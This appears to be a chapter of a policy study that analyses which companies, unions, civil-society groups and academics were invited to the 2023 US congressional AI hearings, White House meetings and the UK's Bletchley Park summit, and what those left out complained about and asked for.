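The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) notice lists the heads of DeepMedia, Reality Defender and Resemble AI, and New Hampshire's secretary of state, as witnesses for a hearing on deepfakes, which were already causing harm. Three of the four witnesses were company executives, the highest share in the series. The League of Women Voters (2024), which has half a million members and supporters, sent a written statement but had no witness.

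Senator Richard Blumenthal's office promoted the last hearing, in September 2024, as a chance to hear experts' "firsthand experience in the industry" (*Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, none of whom appeared on behalf of an AI company: Saunders, Toner, the former Google researcher Margaret Mitchell, and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a Californian group on technology and democracy.

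### Hearings on other subjects

Other committees approached AI through their own areas of work, and their witness lists look different. The table below covers the three Judiciary hearings of 2023 and six others from that year, which were not chosen at random. It sorts witnesses the same way as the table of forum guests, except that trade associations, which lobby for groups of companies, have their own column.

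| Committee and subject | Date (2023) | Witnesses | Companies and investors | Trade associations | Unions | Civil society | Academia | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary: oversight of AI (three hearings) | May–September | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Senate Homeland Security: AI in government | 16 May | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| House Science: innovation | 22 June | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
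| Senate Commerce: transparency | 12 September | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| House Energy and Commerce: data | 18 October | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| House Science: risk management | 18 October | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| House Oversight: White House policy | 6 December | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Businesses and their associations had nine of the 28 places (32 per cent) at the six other hearings, compared with 56 per cent at the Judiciary hearings. The May and September hearings raised the Judiciary average. The July hearing, on catastrophic dangers, had one executive among its three witnesses, about the same share as at the other committees. Replacing one witness on a three-person panel can change its share by 33 percentage points, so these figures are only a rough guide.

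At 10 a.m. on 16 May, as Altman was about to testify in one room of the Dirksen building, the Senate Homeland Security Committee began a hearing in another. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023) page lists a lawyer for the ACLU of Idaho, the chief data scientist of Congress's audit office, two academics and a writer, but no company representatives.

Ritchie Eppink, the ACLU lawyer at the hearing on government agencies' use of AI, had worked on a lawsuit over Idaho's use of secret formulas to cut Medicaid support for adults with developmental disabilities. According to bdpatoday's *First-ever ACLU congressional testimony on artificial intelligence highlights secret algorithms* (2023), the committee invited him because of that case.

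The same committee had invited witnesses from outside the industry before the pause letter appeared, so its choices in May were not a reaction to the later argument about frontier risk. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) page lists two of them at the 8 March hearing: Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

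On 12 September, Senate Commerce opened a hearing on transparency two minutes before the Judiciary subcommittee began questioning Nvidia and Microsoft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the hearing record, lists four witnesses: the head of BSA, a software industry association; the head of WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video; a Carnegie Mellon dean; and a vice president of the Information Technology Industry Council. Half the panel spoke for business, even though the hearing's subject was consumer protection. Two of the four also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn said many discussions of AI had focused on "doomsday scenarios" and asked colleagues not to lose sight of the benefits.

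An emphasis on innovation could also leave workers out. When the House Science Committee met in June, its chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could support AI development in the national interest. According to the committee's record of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said Congress needed help from "the academic community, the private sector, and the open-source community". His witnesses largely fit that description: an investor, the head of the open-source company Hugging Face, a Harvard fellow and the leaders of two research organisations, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. No union testified, although Lucas also spoke of workers' need for new skills.

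The only union witness in the table, actor and screenwriter Clark Gregg, appeared on 18 October. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Safeguarding Data and Innovation* (2023) page lists him under SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union. The Hill described him as a member, so he may have spoken more from his experience as a performer than as an elected union official. The same panel included a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, BSA's chief executive, Emerson Collective's technology chief and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Emerson Collective counts as a company in the table, but it combines investment with philanthropy.

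That afternoon a different House committee, the Science Committee, heard from Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. According to the committee's page *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), she appeared with an official from the government's standards institute, an executive of the data company Scale AI and the co-head of the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

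On 6 December, the day of the last two Insight Forums, the House held a hearing on the White House's AI policy. The House Oversight Committee's page *White House Policy on AI* (2023) lists witnesses from two trade associations and a think tank, along with two academics. Both academics, Daniel Ho of Stanford and Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, had already testified at another of the six hearings. BSA had a witness at three of the six. Committees that did not invite the largest AI companies could still hear from software industry associations, and drew on a fairly small group of experts.

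Some later hearings did include organised labour. ACTE's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on the Potential Uses of AI* (2025) reports that one of the five witnesses at an October 2025 Senate hearing on AI's potential for patients, workers and children led a local branch of the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE.

### Two meetings at the White House

The White House met different groups on different days. In early May 2023, it received OpenAI and the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI CEO to testify today before U.S. Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2023). All four companies were leading AI developers, and no union or rights group attended the meeting.

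On 20 June President Biden met researchers and critics in San Francisco. They included Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology; Jim Steyer of the children's media group Common Sense Media; and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. None of the four ran a large AI developer.

The May meeting included only companies, and the June meeting included hardly any. The two look much more balanced when counted together, but because they were separate, the critics could not answer the executives directly. The companies were also heard more than six weeks earlier.

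### Panels in Britain and at the United Nations

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced systems, and in September it named an advisory board of seven. Three members worked in national security: a deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers concerned with catastrophic risk. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a leader of the medical profession, and the investor Matt Clifford, who was also helping to prepare the Bletchley summit.

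The government chose the members and reserved no places by region, sector or sex. Two of the seven were women. No union, rights group or leading AI company such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had a seat. This panel had the most explicit focus on frontier risk, and most of its members were security officials and safety researchers. Its membership supports the suspicion that such a focus narrows the range of experts, but not the claim that it necessarily gives AI companies the seats.

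The United Nations had a much broader remit and a more open procedure. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, after taking nominations from governments and through a public call. He appointed 39 people to serve in a personal capacity, aiming for a balance of gender, region and expertise. These aims applied to the body as a whole rather than separately to companies, unions and campaigners.

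The rules clearly affected the balance of sexes and regions. The UN body had roughly equal numbers of women and men and members from every region, whereas eight of the nine Judiciary witnesses were men and all nine were based in the United States or Canada. A national legislature has less reason than the UN to invite people from abroad, which partly explains the difference in geography. The rules still allowed people from companies to join the UN body. James Manyika of Google was one of its two co-chairs, and OpenAI and Microsoft each had an executive among the members.

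At Bletchley, governments agreed to commission an international scientific report on AI safety. Its expert advisory panel had a stricter membership rule, under which thirty countries, the European Union and the UN each nominated one representative. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda therefore had one seat each, as did the United States. But no government had to nominate a trade unionist or a campaigner. The panel advised on the report, while Bengio chaired the work and drafted the report with a separate team of writers.

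## Who was invited to the Bletchley Park summit, and who decided?

The best public record of who came to Bletchley Park is a list of organisations dated 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. The UK government listed 120 in all, with 46 under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments besides its own, and seven multilateral organisations, including the United Nations and the European Commission. The list does not name the guests or show how many people each body sent or which day they attended.

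No trade union appears on the list. There was a recent precedent for inviting unions, since three union presidents had joined the heads of the largest AI companies at Schumer's first forum seven weeks earlier. Technology employers had their own places, and techUK, their British trade association, had one too.

### Bodies under unexpected headings

The two largest headings only roughly describe what the organisations did. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, is under industry, but its research arm, Cohere for AI, is under academia and civil society. That heading also includes the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre backed by the government of Abu Dhabi that builds its own large language models. Two funders are there as well. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British public body that funds research, and Open Philanthropy had given grants to other guests, such as the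 Center for AI Safety.

Some non-profit and safety organisations are on the industry list instead. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Conjecture is a London start-up whose main aim was to keep advanced AI under control. EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that grew out of an online community and publishes open-source models. The Omidyar Group brings together the philanthropic and investment organisations of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife Pam.

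Some interests also had more than one entry. Google and Google DeepMind were listed separately. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an entry, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded that summer.

### Sorting the academic and civil-society bodies

The table below sorts the 46 organisations by what they mainly did in 2023, regardless of the views of the people they sent. An organisation counts as a catastrophic-risk group if preventing extreme harm was its main purpose, or the main purpose of its work on AI. It counts as a rights or present-harms group if it mainly defended people's rights or studied the effects of technology already in use. University research centres count as universities here, whereas the table of Insight Forum guests counts policy centres as civil society. Any organisation that does not clearly fit one of these groups is in the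 last row.

| Group | Number | Bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 7 | Alignment Research Center; Center for AI Safety; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Centre for the Governance of AI; Concordia AI; Future of Life Institute; Open Philanthropy |
| Rights and present harms | 6 | Ada Lovelace Institute; African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights; AI Now Institute; Algorithmic Justice League; Center for Democracy and Technology; Mozilla Foundation |
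| Universities and similar institutes | 19 | Berkman Center (Harvard); Blavatnik School of Government; Columbia; ETH AI Center; Institute for Advanced Study; Liverpool John Moores; Mila; National University of Cordoba; National University of Singapore; Oxford Internet Institute; Stanford; Stanford's cyber policy institute; Université de Montréal; University College Cork; Birmingham; California, Berkeley; Oxford; Southern California; Virginia |
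| Other | 14 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency; Alan Turing Institute; British Academy; Brookings Institution; Carnegie Endowment; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Cohere for AI; Collective Intelligence Project; Partnership on AI; RAND; Real ML; Responsible AI UK; Royal Society; Technology Innovation Institute |

Three of the seven catastrophic-risk groups are doubtful cases. The Centre for the Governance of AI studies policy on advanced AI in general. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, works on safety but also advises on Chinese AI policy. Open Philanthropy also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare. Leaving out all three would reduce the row to four. Keeping them and adding Apollo Research and Conjecture from the industry list would raise it to nine.

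The rights row also includes two doubtful cases. The Mozilla Foundation campaigns for an open internet as well as for trustworthy AI. The African Commission is an organ of the African Union, so it would fit at least as well under multilateral organisations. Without these two, the row has four bodies. It could also include the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded to promote responsible use of AI.

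The two camps were therefore roughly similar in size, and both were much smaller than the university group. This partly supports what Emran Mian, a director general at the technology department, told MPs a week after the summit. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, reports him saying that the supposed split between groups worried about present-day risks and those worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold", and that the civil-society guests did not all belong to one side.

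Few organisations in 2023 existed mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe, while a great many worked on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or employment. With equal numbers invited from each camp, a group focused on catastrophe probably had a much better chance of being invited.

An organisation's main purpose also doesn't reliably predict what its guest would say. Chinasa Okolo attended from the Brookings Institution, a general think tank in the last row of the table. She complained in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out harm to the workers who label data for AI systems.

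The academics also disagreed with one another. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of Mila, had repeatedly warned of catastrophe. Ciaran Martin, a professor at the Blavatnik School of Government and former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the security problems were manageable and accepted a version of the distraction argument. In the school's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalled a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at the summit about what the dangers were.

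The academic and civil-society guests were less geographically diverse. About three-quarters of the 46 bodies were based in the United States or Britain. Three of the university entries were the University of Oxford, its Blavatnik School and the Oxford Internet Institute. The National University of Cordoba in Argentina was the only body from Latin America, and the African Commission was the only one from Africa. Martin warned that AI governance risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion" to the governments of most of the world's population.

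### The companies

Half of the 40 organisations on the industry list were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. Nine others were based in Britain, if Google DeepMind counts as British. Alibaba and Tencent came from China.

UKTN classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies and the other six as trade bodies and similar organisations. Of the 34, it counted 18 as larger, established firms and 16 as start-ups or "scaleups", though these 16 tended to be older and bigger than most start-ups. Faculty AI, for example, was founded in 2014. Smaller firms were therefore better represented than one might expect from the famous names, but very young firms mostly were not.

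Some people in the start-up business still felt excluded. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the investment firm OpenOcean, told TNW (2023) that she was disappointed by the focus on big technology companies and the "shutting out of many in the AI startup community".

The companies disagreed about the risks, as those at the Senate hearings had. Martin reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, both made an optimistic case. Conjecture would have given ministers quite different advice.

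### How the organisers chose

In August, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak appointed two representatives for the summit. Matt Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Jonathan Black was a fellow at the Blavatnik School and had been a deputy national security adviser and the government's negotiator at G7 and G20 meetings. The UK government asked them to rally "leading AI nations, companies and experts" before the event.

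In early September Clifford and Black began discussions with countries and some frontier AI companies, as the UK government announced. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, held a roundtable with civil-society groups, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). These companies therefore had early access to the two people most directly responsible for preparing the summit, though civil-society groups did meet the senior minister in charge.

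Both representatives' institutions were on the guest list, which shows how small the circle was. It does not show favouritism, since a research funding agency and a school of government are natural guests at such an event. Mian told MPs that the department "got to know" Bengio through the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, on which both Clifford and Bengio sat. An appointment to advise on frontier risk could thus lead to a bigger role at the summit and afterwards.

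Mian described the guest list as a matter of judgement about which countries, civil-society organisations, academics and universities should join the companies. He did not mention scores, quotas or a call for nominations like the one the UN used for its advisory body that autumn. The introduction to the summit had set only the loose test that guests should already have done some thinking about the subject. An organisation that did not get a place could not easily tell whether officials had judged it unqualified or had run out of room.

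Ministers could overrule their officials. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk to Attend Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit* (2023), civil servants advised against letting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, join by video link because he might overshadow the summit. Donelan and the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, reportedly rejected the advice because it conflicted with the government's support for Israel. The story relies on one unnamed source, but if it is right, foreign policy unrelated to AI shaped at least part of the guest list.

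### The limit of about 100

Officials had said that a small meeting would be more focused, and Clifford added in a post on X that Bletchley Park was also a small venue. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* reported that he expected around 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. This meant "very tough decisions about invitations".

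Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said the organisers would invite only companies that were "building the most powerful models". He said the aim was to make sure that companies building potentially dangerous systems faced proper scrutiny, and he denied that the organisers wanted to "pull up the drawbridge" behind the leading firms.

The final list does not fit this rule very well. Sony and Salesforce were not known for building the most powerful models. Darktrace sold cybersecurity software, Trail of Bits tested other organisations' security, and Rise Networks was a Nigerian social enterprise. They may all have had something useful to say, but the power of a company's models cannot explain why these outsiders were invited and others were not.

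The size limit was not very firm either. The list had 120 organisations besides the British government, so one guest from each would have exceeded the limit of 100. Scientific American put attendance at about 150, while Martin, who was there on the first day, wrote of "just over one hundred people". The figures may refer to different days, or one of them may leave out accompanying officials. If the higher figure is right, the organisers fitted in about 50 more people than planned, so lack of space is a weak explanation for why no union was there.

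### The dispute over China

The most public argument over an invitation was about China. The Independent reported that Britain invited China because of its status as a technology superpower, despite a series of security disputes that included the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as Prime Minister, wrote to him in the week before the summit to say she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China. She asked him to withdraw it, according to City A.M.'s *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that other critics likened the government's position to appeasement.

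Sunak did not withdraw China's invitation. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed on 26 October that China had accepted, but said only that the government expected Chinese delegates to attend, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

Several experts thought Sunak was right. Martin argued that global rules would mean little unless China signed them, and that leaving China out would not slow its AI development. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment* (2023), Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credited Britain with creating a broad forum instead of another meeting like the G7.

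China's invitation also had limits. Its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part on the first day but was missing from the official photograph and public events on the second. The Chinese ministry then said he had attended a ministerial meeting that day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Dowden had already suggested that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China.

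Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned a ministers' track under Donelan for all 28 countries and a smaller session under Sunak on testing AI models. China attended the ministers' track, but Sunak's session was only for countries with aligned values and long-standing security ties. Clifford said the restriction was mainly a question of jurisdiction, because Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. He denied that China had refused to sign the testing agreement, saying that nobody had thought it appropriate to discuss it with Beijing.

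The government could cite frontier risk as its reason for inviting China, a rival power, and security as its reason for keeping China out of one room. Officials gave no comparably detailed public account of why they chose one civil-society group over another.

### Events for people without an invitation

The government promised that the results of its four official October events would "feed directly into the Summit planning". Each event had its own partner and subject:

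| Date (October 2023) | Partner | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI | British strengths in AI safety and chances to work with other countries |
| 12 | British Academy, for the humanities and social sciences | AI for the public good |
| 17 | techUK | Opportunities, risks and solutions in the technology sector |
| 25 | Royal Society, the national academy of sciences | Safety risks across scientific disciplines |

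The UK government published the summit programme on 16 October, including the subjects of all eight first-day roundtables. The techUK and Royal Society events came after that, so they could not change the published list of topics, but they could still inform what officials and ministers said at the roundtables.

The UK government later described a larger effort of 24 events, with the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution as further partners. It said that hundreds of people and organisations took part and that ministers attended most of the events. The events included a business roundtable for chief executives and others for venture capital firms and think tanks. The official summary does not mention one for unions, although it reports concern that AI could affect jobs even when companies deploy it safely.

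Participants also discussed deepfakes, discrimination, online crime and autonomous weapons. Some warned that complex regulation could favour the technology giants over smaller firms and lead to regulatory capture. According to the summary, participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the summit's agenda, but also raised dangers that did not come only from the most advanced systems.

The summary makes it difficult to tell who held which view. Officials wrote that a point in it might come from many participants or just one, and should not be read as a majority opinion. They published the final version on 31 October, the same day as the guest list. A group that was not invited to Bletchley could therefore learn that someone had raised its concern, but not whether anyone would argue for it at the summit the next day.

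All four original partners had places at the summit. Scientists and technology companies could hope that the Royal Society and techUK would pass on what their members had said, but workers had no equivalent body on the list.

Other organisations set up their own discussions, including the AI Fringe. Gina Neff, an academic who studies the social effects of technology, spent the day before the summit there and described it in *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023). People could give their views at such events, but not to the delegations inside Bletchley Park.

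### The smaller meeting on the second day

Clifford told MPs that the organisers had wanted the first day to be "broad and inclusive". The second day had what he called "a separate invite list", with far fewer companies. The organisers invited nine AI developers, all of which signed up to the testing agreement.

Seven of the nine were the companies that had made the first voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers added Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral, a young French company they wanted as a voice for open-source AI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, had joined the commitments in September but were not included in the smaller meeting. The organisers applied the test of building the most powerful models much more strictly here than on the first day.

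Sunak held two sessions, one for governments and international bodies and another that also included companies, academics and civil society, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023). Participants in the second session discussed how governments would test new AI models before release.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and the developers as participants. The ten countries did not include India or any country in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all on the list of 31 October. The statement names no academic or civil-society bodies, although some were present.

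The caption to a group photograph by Neal (2023) gives a better idea of who they were. Behind the political leaders stood sixteen people, ten of them from AI companies. The other six were:

- Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute
- Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank
- Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office
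- Yoshua Bengio
- Eric Schmidt, for his philanthropic venture Schmidt Futures
- Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce

The photograph suggests that companies had a larger share of the outside guests on the second day than on the first. They account for ten of the sixteen outside guests in the caption, or 63 per cent, while industry bodies made up 47 per cent of the non-governmental organisations on the full list. The caption is not an attendance list, however, and it omits Musk, for example.

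The AI Now Institute described Kak as one of three civil-society representatives at the table. The other two may have been Cuéllar and Nelson, but the caption does not show in what capacity anyone attended.

In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned that governments risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. Her audience included senior people from the companies she was criticising.

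She said people at the summit talked as if larger AI systems would inevitably be more capable, but building ever larger systems requires computing power and data that only a few companies control. Her examples were Nvidia's near-monopoly and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. She argued that dependence on so few suppliers could threaten the financial system as well as competition, and that their influence over public institutions was bad for democracy.

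Kak then called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room today". She said that companies could contribute to the discussion, but that people who represented the public should lead it, because the companies had a direct interest in the outcome. She hoped that the next summits, in South Korea and France, would bring together a broader group, including people affected by AI. In a joint statement, civil-society guests also complained that the organisers had invited only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*.

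In her published reaction to the testing agreement, Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent tests before release but called a voluntary deal between companies "fragile" until lawmakers made it binding. She wrote that evaluators would need enough money, access and legal protection to be independent, and that companies should face consequences when tests revealed harm. She also asked what would happen to AI systems already in use, and whose safety the summit was about.

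Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture when he appeared before MPs. He argued that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that a small business should not bear the same burden. That is a good reason to invite the nine developers, but a less persuasive reason to invite so few independent critics, who could have added to the scrutiny Clifford wanted.

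## Who protested about being left out, and what did they ask for?

Many of the people who protested in 2023 had not been invited, but a few had. Amba Kak, for example, had a place on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit and still complained about the guest list. American groups wrote to Congress about its hearings and Insight Forums from June onwards, and on 30 October, two days before the summit opened, a coalition published an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Some protesters asked to be included, and others asked for new laws.

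### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Three organisations coordinated the British letter. The TUC is a federation of 48 British trade unions with 5.5 million members. Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and the Open Rights Group defends privacy and free expression online. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed. The TUC also described the signatories as "more than 100 civil society organisations", but they included individual academics and members of the House of Lords.

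The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They also called it a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They connected the two complaints by saying that the corporations that built these systems also wanted to shape the rules.

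They were concerned about harms that were already happening. They mentioned workers fired by an algorithm, people treated unfairly on loans because of their postcode, biometric surveillance, and small businesses and artists being squeezed out by a few large companies. They did not dismiss future dangers, but argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing them.

They asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed to harm, both at the summit and in the work that followed. With two days to go, the organisers could hardly have redone the guest list, so a seat in the later work was the more realistic request. The letter contained no proposal for a particular law.

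Unions were the letter's most important signatories. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* named Unite, Unison, Prospect and the National Union of Journalists among the British signatories. The International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories, also signed. The AFL-CIO, which had a place at Schumer's first forum but not at Bletchley, signed too.

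Some signatories had recently advised the government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, which the government disbanded in early September.

Other signatories were invited to the summit. The AI Now Institute and Mozilla both signed, and the UK government's list of confirmed guests includes AI Now and the Mozilla Foundation, so a signature is not evidence that the signatory was left out. An invited group could still object that too few others were invited. But AI Now's invitation weakens the claim by Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", because AI Now was one of the industry's best-known critics. The list contains no union, which better supports the claim by Kate Bell,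 the TUC's assistant general secretary, that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation".

Burke also accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set its agenda. In her account, the guests shaped the topic, whereas critics of frontier-risk framing more often suspect that the focus on frontier risk determined who was invited. The letter takes no position on which came first.

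### What ministers said

Members of both Houses of Parliament had been asking about civil society since June. On 12 June, a member of the House of Lords asked in a written question how the government would ensure that academics, civil society and people who had experienced "algorithmic harm" were properly represented. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that the summit would bring together key countries, leading technology companies and researchers, a list that did not include civil society.

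On 26 June the Archbishop of York told the Lords he was concerned that the summit would gather business leaders, and asked whether people from civil society would be invited. Camrose answered that the government had not yet decided on the guests or the agenda, but there would be "a broad church", according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In July the Labour MP Darren Jones asked what consultation had taken place with civil society. In reply, the government again listed countries, companies and researchers, and pointed to its wider consultation on AI regulation.

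By early September the UK government had changed its description of the invitees to countries, technology organisations, "academia and civil society". Questions in Parliament may have contributed to the change, or officials may have decided on it over the summer. The new description did not mention unions.

Baroness O'Grady, a former general secretary of the TUC, asked whether the summit would address hiring and firing by algorithm, intrusive surveillance and discrimination at work, and whether ministers planned to invite the TUC. Parallel Parliament records that Camrose opened his answer by saying the summit would focus on frontier risks from the most advanced systems. Of all these answers, his comes closest to citing the summit's subject as a reason for leaving unions out, though only indirectly. A minister could have counted the TUC as civil society.

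According to another written answer, officials had also met unions, among other groups, in roundtables and workshops on AI policy. The TUC's complaint was about who took part in the summit, so these meetings only partly address it.

The day after the open letter, the UK government published its summary of the pre-summit events. Officials wrote that they had welcomed discussion there of "the broadest possible impacts of AI". They also promised that the new AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI models, would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as more extreme risks. This partly addressed the protesters' complaint about the agenda but did not give them a seat.

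Sunak had already defended the choice of topic in a speech on 26 October. Computer Weekly reported that he said people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be so serious that governments should deal with it. After the summit, its organisers told MPs that they had taken "a quite broad view" of safety, according to UK Parliament's record. They pointed to sessions on how AI would affect society as well as on misuse.

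Guests at one of the summit's roundtables accepted part of the protesters' case. According to the chairs' summaries (UK government, 2023), they concluded that governments should seek out a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, alongside technical experts and civil society, for example to sit on government advisory boards.

### A statement from inside the summit

Some of the civil-society guests issued a joint communique on 1 November, the summit's first day. Seven organisations and five individuals signed the Center for Democracy & Technology's *UK AI Safety Summit Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). The individuals included Alondra Nelson, Marietje Schaake of Stanford (a former member of the European Parliament) and Deborah Raji (a guest at Schumer's first forum).

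The signatories asked mainly for regulation. They wanted governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, and then to pass new ones requiring independent tests at every stage of a system's development and use. They also wanted people to be able to get redress when things went wrong, and regulators to have the power to impose sanctions. They preferred binding rules to voluntary ones and, citing cars, aircraft and the life sciences, argued that safety rules could help innovation.

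They also set out conditions for any new institute that might come out of the summit. Researchers should study AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and ask whether it was the right tool for the job. Research that informed policy should be independent of the companies, which "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". Governments should not cite the need for more research to delay protections that the evidence already justified.

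The signatories raised the guest list last. They warned that their own views could not represent all the communities AI affected, because the organisers had invited so few civil-society groups. They wanted a wider range of voices, particularly from outside the richer countries of the "Global North". No union signed, but the text's first example of harm is software that manages workers and influences their pay.

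Scientific American reported that 11 organisations had accused the summit of doing the world a disservice by focusing on future risks. The published wording is milder. The signatories wrote that frontier models "may have motivated the Summit" and asked governments to address "the full range of risks", including current ones. They described action on present harms as groundwork for dealing with later dangers, as the letter to Sunak did.

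The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, was the only one of the seven catastrophic-risk groups at the summit to sign. There is no way to tell whether the other six refused or were never asked. The centre's support suggests that an organisation can worry about catastrophe and still want rules for present harms and a broader guest list. Four of the six rights and present-harms groups signed in their own name, and Raji listed the Mozilla Foundation as one of her affiliations.

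Individual signatories went further than the joint communique. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Scientific American she had worried that a narrow focus on long-term safety "might distract" from harms to people's rights. Schaake said the process should not be "an opportunity for capture by companies". The communique may have left out such remarks because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was present, or because a moderate tone seemed likely to carry more weight with governments.

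Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who attended Schumer's fourth forum that day and did not sign, doubted that a longer list of risks would be enough. Companies' eagerness to accept a risk-based approach "set off red flags" for her. She wanted governments to start with people's rights and ask how to protect them. If she was right, companies could still have had an advantage even if the discussion moved from catastrophe to present harms.

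### The Fringe and the People's Summit

The AI Fringe ran in London and elsewhere in Britain from 30 October to 3 November. Its organisers described it as a complement to the official summit, not a rival. The CBI, an employers' group, told its members that most events were open to anyone and many would be livestreamed.

The summit and the Fringe had some participants in common. Five organisations edited the AI Fringe's later report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*. Three of them, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Responsible AI UK and the company Faculty, were on the summit's guest list. The other two were Connected by Data, which had helped to organise the protest letter, and the communications firm Milltown Partners.

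In the report, civil-society groups complained of "an absence of public and civil society voices" in decisions about AI policy. They wanted the public to take part in the work of the AI Safety Institute and the technology department. They also wanted Parliament to pass a law giving regulators access to information about AI systems. They thought voluntary codes of the kind governments had discussed at Bletchley did not make companies put safety first.

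A citizens' jury called the People's Panel on AI followed the Fringe and reviewed the results of the summit. Its members recommended a governance system "that places citizens at the heart of decision making". This was closer to what the letter to Sunak had asked for than anything at Bletchley, but the panel advised from outside, and no government had agreed to follow its recommendations.

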